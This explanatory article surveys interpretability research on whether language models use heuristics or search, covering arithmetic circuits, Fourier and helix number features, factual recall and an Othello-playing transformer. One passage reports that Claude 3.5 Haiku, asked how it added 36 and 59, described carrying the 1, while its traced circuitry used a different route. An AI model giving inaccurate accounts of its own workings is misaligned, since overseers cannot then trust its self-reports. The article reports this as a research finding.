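# Learned heuristics and runtime search in question-answering models

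## What counts as a heuristic and what counts as search

A language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and the best of them now answer questions in mathematics, programming and science that most people can't answer. Researchers disagree about how models compute these answers. A model may use heuristics, a huge number of rough rules learned in training, each of which pushes the answer one way when some pattern appears in the question. It may instead use search, which here means trying out several possibilities while working on the question, comparing them and keeping the best, not searching the web. It may also do some of each. The difference affects where a model will fail and, some researchers think, whether it can pursue goals.

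### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the token's initial hidden state. The hidden states then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which adds to them.

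A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it computes a relevance weight for every position up to that point, takes a weighted average of the information there, and adds the result to the hidden state. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". The MLP transforms the information at each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a grid of learned weights to get a longer list of numbers, sets the negative ones to zero or does something similar, multiplies the list by another grid, and adds the resulting vector back to the hidden state. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron.

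If h is the hidden state that enters a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, expands these equations across all the layers. The hidden state at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers below have added. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a score for each token in its vocabulary. This additive design suits small, separate rules because the effects of thousands of neurons add up. A neuron's input weights determine which pattern activates it, and its output weights determine the direction in which it changes the hidden state.

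A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it yields one output token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again. Within a pass, a layer can build only on what the layers below it have computed, so the number of layers limits the number of sequential steps, and some questions need more steps than that. The model can take more steps by writing tokens, because every layer can work on them in the next pass. This is why developers train models to write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the final answer. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who describes chain of thought as a way to get something like memory out of models that are "otherwise static and feed-forward".

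### One puzzle solved three ways

Consider a puzzle in which the goal is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets. One answer is (7 − 8/8) × 4.

A lookup table stores the answers. People often play this game with cards worth 1 to 13, and since the order of the cards does not matter, there are only 1,820 possible hands. A table listing an answer or the word "impossible" for each hand would play perfectly without doing any arithmetic, but it would be useless if the target changed to 25. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar machine for conversation, which finds whatever a person types in a giant database and returns the stored reply. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally such machines. They memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for memorising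 is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

A heuristic is a simple learned rule that responds to some pattern in the input and pushes the answer in one direction, with no guarantee of being right. For the hand 4, 7, 8 and 8, one such rule might be "24 is 4 × 6, so if there is a 4, make 6 from the rest." The remaining 7, 8 and 8 allow at most 192 expressions. Another rule, that dividing two equal numbers gives 1, leads to 7 − 8/8 = 6. Rules like these fail on some hands. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, the obvious move is 3 × 8, but 3, 8 and 8 can't make 8, and 3, 3 and 8 can't make 3. The answer is 8 ÷ (3 − 8/3), which requires making 1/3, an unlikely number to aim for.

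A program can search by brute force without any feel for numbers. Four numbers have 24 orders, the three gaps between them have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 choices of operation, and there are 5 ways to place the brackets, so the program has up to 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions to try. With 4, 7, 8, 8, half of these are repeats because the two 8s are the same. The program can try them in a fixed order and back up whenever a line of attempts fails, which is called depth-first search. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) describes the version for logic puzzles, in which the program fills in one item at a time, tries its remaining values in order, backs up when none fits, and stops at the first complete solution. On 4, 7, 8, 8, such a program might begin with 4 + 7 = 11, then 11 + 8 = 19, and find that 19 and the last 8 make 27, 11, 152 or 2.375. It backs up one step, tries 11 − 8 = 3, and soon reaches 3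 × 8 = 24. It has found (4 + 7 − 8) × 8, which the "make 6" rule would never have led to, and it stops after trying seven complete expressions.

### Between a stored answer and a full search

As a working definition, a system searches when it generates several candidates, evaluates them, and chooses among them based on the evaluation. The LessWrong post *searching for searching for search* notes that search can take many forms and that no widely accepted definition covers them all.

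"Algorithm" is a broader term for any procedure with definite steps that gives the right result for every input of some kind. The brute-force program above is an algorithm that searches, but column addition with carrying does not search because it never has rival candidates to compare. A model could likewise learn a general and reliable method without ever searching, so evidence that it does more than memorise does not by itself show that it plans.

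Amortisation means doing the search before the question arrives. For example, someone could run the brute-force program on all 1,820 hands and train a network on the results, and the network would then reply to a hand in a single forward pass. The network could have learned a table, a set of heuristics or a general method, and we cannot tell which just from knowing that its training data came from a search. Similarly, a person who has played the game for years can respond quickly to much of what once took trial and error.

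Heuristics and search also work together, as in A*, a standard algorithm for finding a lowest-cost path to a goal. For each partial path n, A* computes f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the cost so far and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost, and it always extends the path with the lowest f. ("Heuristic" here means a numerical estimate, which is slightly narrower than the rules above.) If h is zero everywhere, A* is guided only by the cost so far and spreads out in all directions. If h equals the true remaining cost, A* can go straight to the goal with almost no searching. Most useful heuristics fall in between, and *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) explains that tighter estimates generally let the algorithm discard more possibilities without examining them. Better learned heuristics therefore replace more of the search.

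Working systems sit at many points along this range. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network, in which hand-written pattern-matchers suggest where to look and an evolutionary search tests and refines the candidates. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Other systems use a language model as the pattern-matcher. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) surveys designs such as Tree of Thoughts, in which an ordinary search algorithm selects which partial solution to work on next and calls a language model to extend and grade it. These systems clearly search, because the search is written in their program code. It is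 harder to tell whether a language model searches on its own, because any search would have to take place in its hidden states or in the text it writes.

### Whether heuristics could be enough

People who expect strong models to search usually argue that there are too many possible situations for training to cover. Each choice in a hard problem opens up several more, so the number of situations multiplies with every step of the solution, and training can include only a small fraction of them. They conclude that a system that does well on hard questions unlike those in its training must work out part of the answer at runtime, by planning. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, johnswentworth (2022) explained why one might expect trained systems to contain a general search procedure.

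Many sceptics about language models accept the same premise and draw the opposite conclusion. Millière and Buckner describe a position on which models only interpolate, meaning they do well on cases similar enough to their training examples and are unreliable elsewhere. Its supporters point to models that solve advanced mathematics problems but fail a reworded trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. The past two years have made this position harder to hold in its simple form. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), recalls that a team at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models under surprisingly simple conditions, and that such models then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a well-known open problem in mathematics.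 Marcus reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who reviewed that model's full output, said it often succeeds by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed". That sounds much like search, at least in the written reasoning, but it doesn't show what happened in the hidden layers.

The other camp rejects the premise. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, also a LessWrong post, defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data, and proposes that a network's computation consists of many of these. Heuristics in one layer feed those in later layers, so a network can answer a new question by combining existing heuristics in a new way. The post guesses that each forward pass uses between a thousand and a million heuristics, and argues that learning more of them and combining them better may be all that very capable AI requires. In a November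 2024 edit, the author predicted that deep neural networks would continue to rely on heuristics for the next ten years, however powerful they became. The best-known evidence comes from arithmetic, where *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* traced a model's answers to many neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern.

The author also names two weaknesses, both serious. Simple rules are easier for researchers to find than complicated structures, so the evidence so far will lean towards heuristics whatever the truth is. And with no limit on the number of heuristics, almost any computation can be broken down into simple functions, including a search. The author allows that a model may search or plan, and proposes only that heuristics would carry out the process, which is compatible with the search view. The two views differ over how the simple pieces are organised. Each neuron in a network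 might be a trivial rule and the whole network might still generate candidates, score them and pick one, just as each step of the brute-force program is a trivial sum. Or the rules might each contribute directly to the answer without any candidates being generated, which would be a "bag of heuristics" in the strict sense. On familiar questions the two arrangements can give identical answers.

### Looking inside a network

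A model's answers often don't show whether it is using a heuristic or a search. *Many Solutions, One Answer* tested language models on puzzles with several valid solutions, to see whether a model's default solution is the one that a search in a fixed order would reach first. An ordering rule often predicted the default on new problems. But in these puzzles, the item with the fewest options left is also the one the clues mention most often, so a model whose answers fit a rule that starts with that item might be counting options or simply favouring the most-mentioned name. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers examine the network's internal workings, mainly with three tools.

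A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information out of a network's hidden states. For example, they can collect hidden states from thousands of sentences and train a probe to predict whether each sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the probe is accurate on sentences outside its training data, the hidden states carry that information.

In ablation, researchers set part of the hidden state, or the output of some component, to zero or to its average value. If the model's answers get worse, the answers depended on that part. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy part of the hidden state from one run into the other. Suppose that in the earlier puzzle, a model given 4, 7, 8, 8 forms the intermediate target 6 in its middle layers. Given 3, 9, 9, 9, it would need the target 8 instead, because (9 − 9/9) × 3 = 24. If researchers copy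 the supposed target from the second run into the first, a model that builds its answer from the target should make 8 out of 7, 8 and 8, write (7 + 8/8) × 4, and arrive at 32. This predicted wrong answer would be much better evidence that the model uses the target than a general drop in accuracy would be.

Researchers often put a number on the effect. Let M be some measure of the model's output, such as how strongly it favours one answer over another. Barez and colleagues give the share of the difference between two runs that a patch carries over:

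(M after the patch − M in the run that receives it) ÷ (M in the run it came from − M in the run that receives it)

A value near 1 means that the copied part accounts for most of the difference, and a value near 0 means that it accounts for almost none of it.

Patching and ablation are necessary because a successful probe shows only that information is present, and hidden states contain a great deal of information that the rest of the network never uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on a model's final layer to predict the right answer, using only trials where the model had answered incorrectly. The probe was correct 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same point by ablation. Removing features that both a probe and the model relied on changed the model's output far more often than removing features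 that only the probe relied on.

A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions where the objects were, but patching those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the same positions flipped the prediction, though probes found little trace of the count there. A probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

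Interventions also have limits. Networks often do the same job in several places, so an ablation may change nothing because another component takes over. Barez and colleagues require that removing a circuit, a set of components thought to produce some behaviour, impairs that behaviour, and that the circuit alone reproduces it. They report that in practice a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, and the remainder may include the unusual cases where a planning step would matter most. Even a perfect patching result on the puzzle above would not show whether the model used search, because a heuristic can also set a target of 6. Evidence of search would have to include the targets that the model considered and rejected.

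## How language models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test of the heuristics view because researchers can list every question of a given kind, and they know all the answers and several ways to find them. For 226 − 68, the school method works from the right: 8 from 16 leaves 8, 6 from 11 leaves 5, and after two borrows the 2 in front has become 1, which gives 158. The same steps work for numbers of any length. A language model might have learned this algorithm or memorised the answer, or it might do something else.

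The school method, which works digit by digit, is awkward for most of the models in this section because they treat a number like 226 as a single token. They start with one vector for the whole number rather than one for each digit.

### The circuit behind 226 − 68

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* examines Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, two models from Meta with 8 and 70 billion learned weights, and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. None had extra training in arithmetic. Each question used two numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions (ignoring remainders) and 84% of multiplications. GPT-J got only 9% of subtractions right, and Pythia-6.9B got 4%. The paper analyses only questions that a model answered correctly, so its account of subtraction in the older models covers a small minority of cases.

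The relevant components were found by activation patching, which replaced the activations of one attention head or MLP at a time with those from a random second question, such as 21 + 17. A component mattered if this lowered the probability of the original answer, 158, or raised that of the second answer, 38. The first MLP mattered at the positions of the two numbers, where its neurons detect simple properties, such as being greater than 100 or ending in 8. Three attention heads then copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign, where the MLPs in the upper half of the network do the rest of the computation.

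To check that this circuit was complete, the researchers replaced the output of everything outside it with an average over many arithmetic questions, and computed its faithfulness:

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) ÷ (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

NL is the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any token, and "nothing" means that averages replace every component. F averaged 0.96. Multiplication had the lowest F, at 0.90, and needed 20 attention heads, while the other operations needed 6. An average of 0.96 does not mean that 96% of the answers stayed right, because a right answer that comes a close second still scores almost as high as one that comes first.

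In Llama3-8B, a probe could pick the right answer out of 1,000 possibilities only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. In those layers the circuit contains only MLPs, so the MLPs must be writing the answer. Patching individual neurons there showed that about 200 per layer (roughly 1.5%), or 3,200 in total, were enough for high faithfulness on each operation. About 45% of the important neurons for an operation were unique to it.

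### How weak rules single out 158

Plots of how strongly each of these neurons responds to every pair of numbers show several patterns. One neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the tokens in that range. Others respond to a remainder (for example, whether the first number is even), to a digit in a certain place, or to two equal numbers. In subtraction, a neuron that responds to equal numbers raises the score of 0. Some neurons respond to one of the two numbers and don't raise the score of any particular answer, and these seem to provide input to later neurons.

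No single neuron of this kind comes close to producing 158, but the table shows how a few could do it together. The range rule is the real one above, and the other three are invented to match the types the researchers found. Each rule adds one point to the numbers it fits.

| Rule about the answer | 158 | 153 | 168 | 152 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
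| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each rival fails one rule, so 158 leads by one point. The model's last step converts scores to probabilities exponentially, so a one-point lead makes 158 about 2.7 times as likely as each rival. If ten neurons implemented each rule, the lead would be ten points and the ratio about 22,000. The model can apply a rule about the answer without first computing the answer. For example, the difference of two even numbers is always even, and the answer's remainder on division by 5 follows from the remainders of 226 and 68.

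To test how many of the 3,200 neurons work like this, the researchers wrote a program that compared the questions each neuron responds to most with the questions each rule covers, and counted an overlap of at least 60% as a match. The program matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule. But it had many rules to try, with ranges of several widths, remainders for eleven divisors and a great many digit patterns, and the researchers chose the 60% threshold after estimating the number of false matches by hand. The result shows that most of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns, but not that the matching rule captures everything a neuron does.

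The ablations are better evidence. When the researchers switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy on the questions that type's rule covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on other questions. The limited drop makes sense if several rules support the same answer. Without the "even" row in the table, for example, 158 only ties with 153. The researchers then worked out which rules should apply to each question and removed neurons of those types. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. So they could predict which neurons the model relies on for a question from the numbers in the question and its answer.

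They explain the failures less fully. They compared 50 questions that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, and the wrong ones had *more* matching neurons on average. The total push towards the right answer was slightly smaller on the wrong ones, which suggests that the rules were present but too weak. They don't explain why the rules would be weaker on some questions than on others.

The researchers also followed Pythia through its training, from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic reasonably well, to step 143,000. The neurons took on their final roles gradually. At each stage, neurons already in their final roles accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average, and removing 25 relevant neurons per layer always brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, although Pythia still got only 30% of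 additions right at the end of training.

### Waves and dials

Remainder rules follow repeating patterns, since evenness repeats every 2 numbers and the last digit every 10. Another line of work describes these patterns as waves and finds them more orderly than a list of rules would suggest.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues further trained GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, on adding numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.74% of questions outside its training set correctly. They also read off the answer the model would give if it stopped after each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct sum. For 15 + 93, some later layers raised the scores of all even numbers or of all numbers ending in 8, while others raised the scores of all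 numbers near 108.

A Fourier transform splits any list of scores into waves. A wave with period T that peaks at the answer s gives a number n the score

cos(2π(n − s) ÷ T)

With T = 2, the answer 108 scores 1 and its neighbours score −1, but 110 also scores 1. With T = 520, 108 scores 1 and 109 scores 0.99993, so this wave shows roughly where the answer is but can't separate neighbours. In GPT-2-XL, the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. To test whether the model depends on such waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the slow waves (periods above about 10) or the fast ones and remeasured accuracy.

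| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLPs therefore supply the size of the answer. Attention contributes most to computing remainders, but the MLPs must help, because removing the fast waves from both does far more damage than removing them from attention alone. The model's errors also support this division. Without the MLPs' slow waves, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit, while without attention's fast waves they were off by less than 6.

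These waves seem to come from ordinary text, since they are already present in the vectors that pre-trained models assign to number tokens. A small version of GPT-2 that learned addition from scratch reached 54% accuracy, but when Zhou and colleagues gave it the number vectors from a pre-trained model and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs. They could not inspect the insides of the larger models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but all of those models' addition errors were multiples of 10, which they took as a hint of the same mechanism. This is weak evidence, because forgetting a carry in the school method also produces an error of 10 or 100.

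Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a procedure by which models add. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe a number a as represented by nine quantities: a itself, for its size, and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair gives a position on a dial with T marks. They call this representation a generalised helix because combining a dial with a straight line makes a helix.

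Numbers can be added on a dial by adding their angles. On the ten-mark dial, 7 sits at 252° and 8 at 288°. Their sum is 540°, or one and a half turns, which lands on 5, the last digit of 15. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm and trace it through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers being added, a and b, to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and MLPs in later layers turn it into scores for number tokens.

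Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the description by patching. Copying the whole hidden state for the first number, a, from a correct run into a run with a different a raised the right answer's score by 8.34 at the best layer. Inserting only the fitted nine-part helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for an equally compact summary from a standard statistical method and 3.09 for a polynomial. So for addition, the helix captures most of what the model uses. The researchers suspect that the MLPs carry out the central step by applying the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this computation in the network. They also found the helix for a + b less influential in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they allow that the Clock may be one of several methods.

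### Size and last digit in Claude

A stronger model divides the work in a similar way. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method that replaces a model's MLPs with more readable components trained to imitate them, then maps how these components influence one another on a single question. Researchers at Anthropic used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In one path, components for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a rough estimate, "the sum is near 92". In a second path, a component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "the sum ends in 5", and only 95 fits both results. In general, if the estimate is off by less than 5 and the last digit is correct, only one answer is possible, so the model never needs an explicit carry.

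The "6 plus 9" component is in effect one entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it in text that isn't written as a sum. For example, it becomes active when the model has to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the component for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This swap is stronger evidence than the map, which traces an imitation of the model and could be wrong about the original. The researchers also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the school method of carrying the 1.

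### Is a repeating pattern a heuristic?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* classifies a neuron that responds to even answers as a remainder heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe the same neuron as reading the answer's position on a cycle of length two. Both teams studied GPT-J, and they partly agree. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* accepts that models use Fourier features but argues that these are one part of a larger collection. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the most influential 1% of GPT-J's neurons as combinations of waves, and the modelled neurons achieved about 75% of the performance of the real ones. The teams disagree about how such neurons work together.

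In principle, estimating a sum's size and working out its last digit is an algorithm, since it gives the right sum whenever both steps are correct. In the Clock account, unlike in a pure bag of heuristics, later layers read from a shared intermediate result, the helix for a + b. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers can insert the a + b helix from one sum into another. If the Clock account is right, the model should then give the first sum's answer, whatever the two original numbers were. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a similar experiment, inserting a fitted a + b helix at the last position. At some layers, this nine-part helix did better than a 27-part statistical summary.

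Another useful test would be to leave a whole block of numbers out of training, such as every sum that involves a number from 120 to 140. Rules tied to particular ranges should fail on those sums, while a dial should still work. GPT-2-XL's 99.74% accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two, because the test questions were a random tenth of all the pairs, and the training set contained many close neighbours of them.

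For addition, the evidence leans towards a shared intermediate result, so "bag of heuristics" is a slightly misleading description. It seems more accurate for multiplication and division. The helix did worse than the plain statistical summary for dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5, and the multiplication circuit was the largest and least faithful of the four. All the large models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than today's best, so these descriptions may not apply to newer models. The one comparison by size found a similar mechanism in Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B.

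Neither description involves search, because nothing in these circuits takes a candidate answer and tests it, for example by adding 68 to 158 to see whether the result is 226. The model does give scores to other answers, such as 152 and 168, but every language model scores every token. Counting that as search would mean that any network that outputs probabilities is searching.

### Longer sums and multiplication

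Combining an estimate of a sum with its last digit gets harder as numbers grow, because the estimate must be within about 5 of the true sum. That means an accuracy of about 5% for a sum near 100, but 0.005% for a sum near 100,000. Models also split long numbers into several tokens and normally write the leading token first, even though it can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 49,998 + 50,001 is 99,999, but 49,999 + 50,001 is 100,000.

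The addition studies above used two numbers at a time, and a table for two last digits has only 100 entries. A table for ten last digits would need ten billion, so a model adding many numbers has to combine them in stages, and each stage uses layers. Eight numbers take three stages if the model adds them in pairs and then adds the results in pairs, and seven if it keeps a running total.

Transformers seem able to learn exact arithmetic. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained one to add numbers with many digits, and report in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* that they verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases, and know of no way it fails. But they trained it only to add, and training on general text doesn't seem to make models that exact.

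Multiplication is harder to learn, even with special training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with each digit as its own token and the lowest digit first. The model got 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the entire answers. A 12-layer version did no better, although the paper cites another team that reached 95% by training a model with two billion weights.

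The middle digits of the answer are the hard ones. If a₀ and b₀ are the lowest digits of the two numbers, column k of the product needs the sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1. This total, ĉₖ, gives both the digit to write, ĉₖ mod 10, and the carry, ĉₖ ÷ 10 rounded down. In 8331 × 5015, an example from Bai and colleagues, the fourth column from the right is 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 = 48, and a carry of 1 makes 49, so the digit is 9 and the carry is 4. Through the carries, that digit depends on ten separate products. The lowest digit depends on one, and the top digit follows largely from the rough size of the two numbers. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained in the ordinary way learned the two lowest digits and the top one first, then the third-lowest, and never the four in between, so it learned only the digits that simple rules can mostly get.

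They then trained the same small network on examples that at first included the written working, and removed eight more tokens of it after every round of training until only the question and the answer remained. This model got 100% of the test questions right. In its first layer, each attention head picks out a pair of digits and stores information about their product at an earlier position in the text. The second layer collects the products that each column needs. The model represents digits using waves of period 2, 5 and 10, much as the pre-trained models do. Repeating patterns can therefore be part of an accurate method, so finding them in a model doesn't show that it relies on loose heuristics.

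Bai and colleagues also trained the two-layer network in the ordinary way, without written intermediate steps, but added a penalty whenever its hidden states failed to predict ĉₖ. Accuracy rose to 99%. The network was therefore capable of learning to multiply, but ordinary training had stalled before finding the method. They attribute that failure to long-range dependencies, meaning that each middle digit needs information from many distant positions at once.

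*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that diagnosis. It argues that the long-range dependency comes from how the computation is laid out, not from multiplication itself, because long multiplication as children learn it uses two digits and a carry at each step. This is a fair point about the task, but it does little to weaken the experiment. Children can work this way because they write down the partial products. A model that must answer at once can keep them only in its hidden states, and the small transformer learned to do so only when its training included the intermediate steps or rewarded it for tracking the running total.

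## How models recall facts and track the state of a game or a map

A model can learn the rules of arithmetic once and reuse them, but it can't work out most facts from general rules. Nothing in the words "Eiffel Tower" implies Paris, so a model can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" only if training has stored the link somewhere in its weights. The weights also store what the tower is made of, who it is named after and which country it is in, so the model has to select the fact that completes the sentence.

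### Facts as sums of evidence

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest way an MLP could store a fact. If one neuron becomes active when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, a single large weight from that neuron to an output meaning "in San Francisco" is enough to store the bridge's location. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives a similar account but treats it as an idealised case, because networks represent far more features than they have neurons. Networks do this by spreading each feature over many neurons so that features overlap, which researchers call superposition.

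Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J get from question to answer. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple), and kept only those the model completed correctly. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, they blocked attention to earlier words for a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. So information about what the question asks reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

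The hidden state at the subject's position comes to hold many associations with the subject. Researchers converted this state into word scores, as if the model had to answer at that point. For the American footballer Joe Montana, the top words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". On average, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. A position can read only the text before it, so when the subject comes first, the model retrieves these associations before it reaches the words that specify which fact is wanted.

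Attention then usually picks out the answer. For 68.2% of the prompts, the model's answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's output to the last position. That word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention did more than copy the strongest association.

An attention layer has several heads, each of which selects positions to read from and copies information from them. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that contributions from heads with different roles add up to determine the answer. They studied 106 prompts covering ten kinds of fact, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. Because a hidden state is a sum, and its final conversion to word scores is close to linear, they could calculate how much each component adds to each word's score. They also split each head's contribution by the words it had read from.

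| Component | What it promotes for "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" | Average share of the right answer's score, all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads, which read the subject | Things linked to the tower, such as France and Paris | 18% |
| Relation heads, which read "is in the country of" | Countries in general, such as England, France and Germany | 24% |
| Mixed heads, which read both | Both kinds of word, with France ahead | 27% |
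| MLPs at the last position | Countries in general | 30% |

The shares leave out several components that push against the right answer. Subject heads mostly ignore the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote nearly the same list of countries whatever the subject is. France ranks first because both kinds of head promote it. Belgium, another country, came second, and Paris, which is associated with the subject, came third. If the prompt ended with "is in the city of", both kinds of head would promote Paris. Removing the direct contribution of any one of the four groups made the model's predictions worse for every kind of fact the researchers reported.

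Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a network that must decide whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the multiples of 6, or it could add 1 point if the number is divisible by 2, add 1 point if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5 from the total. Then 12 scores 0.5, 8 scores −0.5, and only multiples of 6 score above zero. Neither divisibility test is enough alone, but the sum gives the right answer for every whole number, including those not seen in training.

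Larger models may combine some of their evidence in stages before the final sum, as Pythia-6.9B does. Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head in that model that promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, although it took information only from the words "plays the sport of". Earlier attention had already copied information about the player onto those words. When the researchers blocked that copying, the head promoted the same sports for every player. They didn't study questions that chain two facts, though they suggest that addition might help there too.

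The division of labour that Geva and colleagues found does not hold in every family of models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) switched off attention and MLPs in several families. Recall depended mostly on MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models, but on early attention layers in Alibaba's Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen. Neither the number of attention heads nor the type of attention explained the difference.

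*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical construction of a small transformer that stores codes for all of a subject's facts in that subject's vector, so the rest of the network only has to select the right code. With N subjects and R kinds of fact, a lookup table needs N × R entries, while the number of neurons this transformer needs for selection grows in proportion to R log N, which is far smaller when there are millions of subjects. The construction shows what a transformer could do, and trained models may work differently, but it matches the sequence that Geva and colleagues observed, in which the model gathers a subject's facts first and selects one later.

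Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a failure called the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this happens because training on the sentence strengthens a route from the vector for A to the word B, but not the route from B back to A. They call their evidence for this indirect.

### A board inside an Othello model

A model can look up each stored fact separately, without any overall picture, but in a game, one move can change which moves are legal all over the board. Researchers use the term "world model" for an internal representation that the network uses to make predictions and that captures the situation a text describes.

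In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They trained it to predict the next move from lists of squares such as C5 or A4, without giving it the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

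Li and colleagues then removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and trained the model again. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't have been repeating memorized games. Its training data might still have included some of the same positions, though, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.

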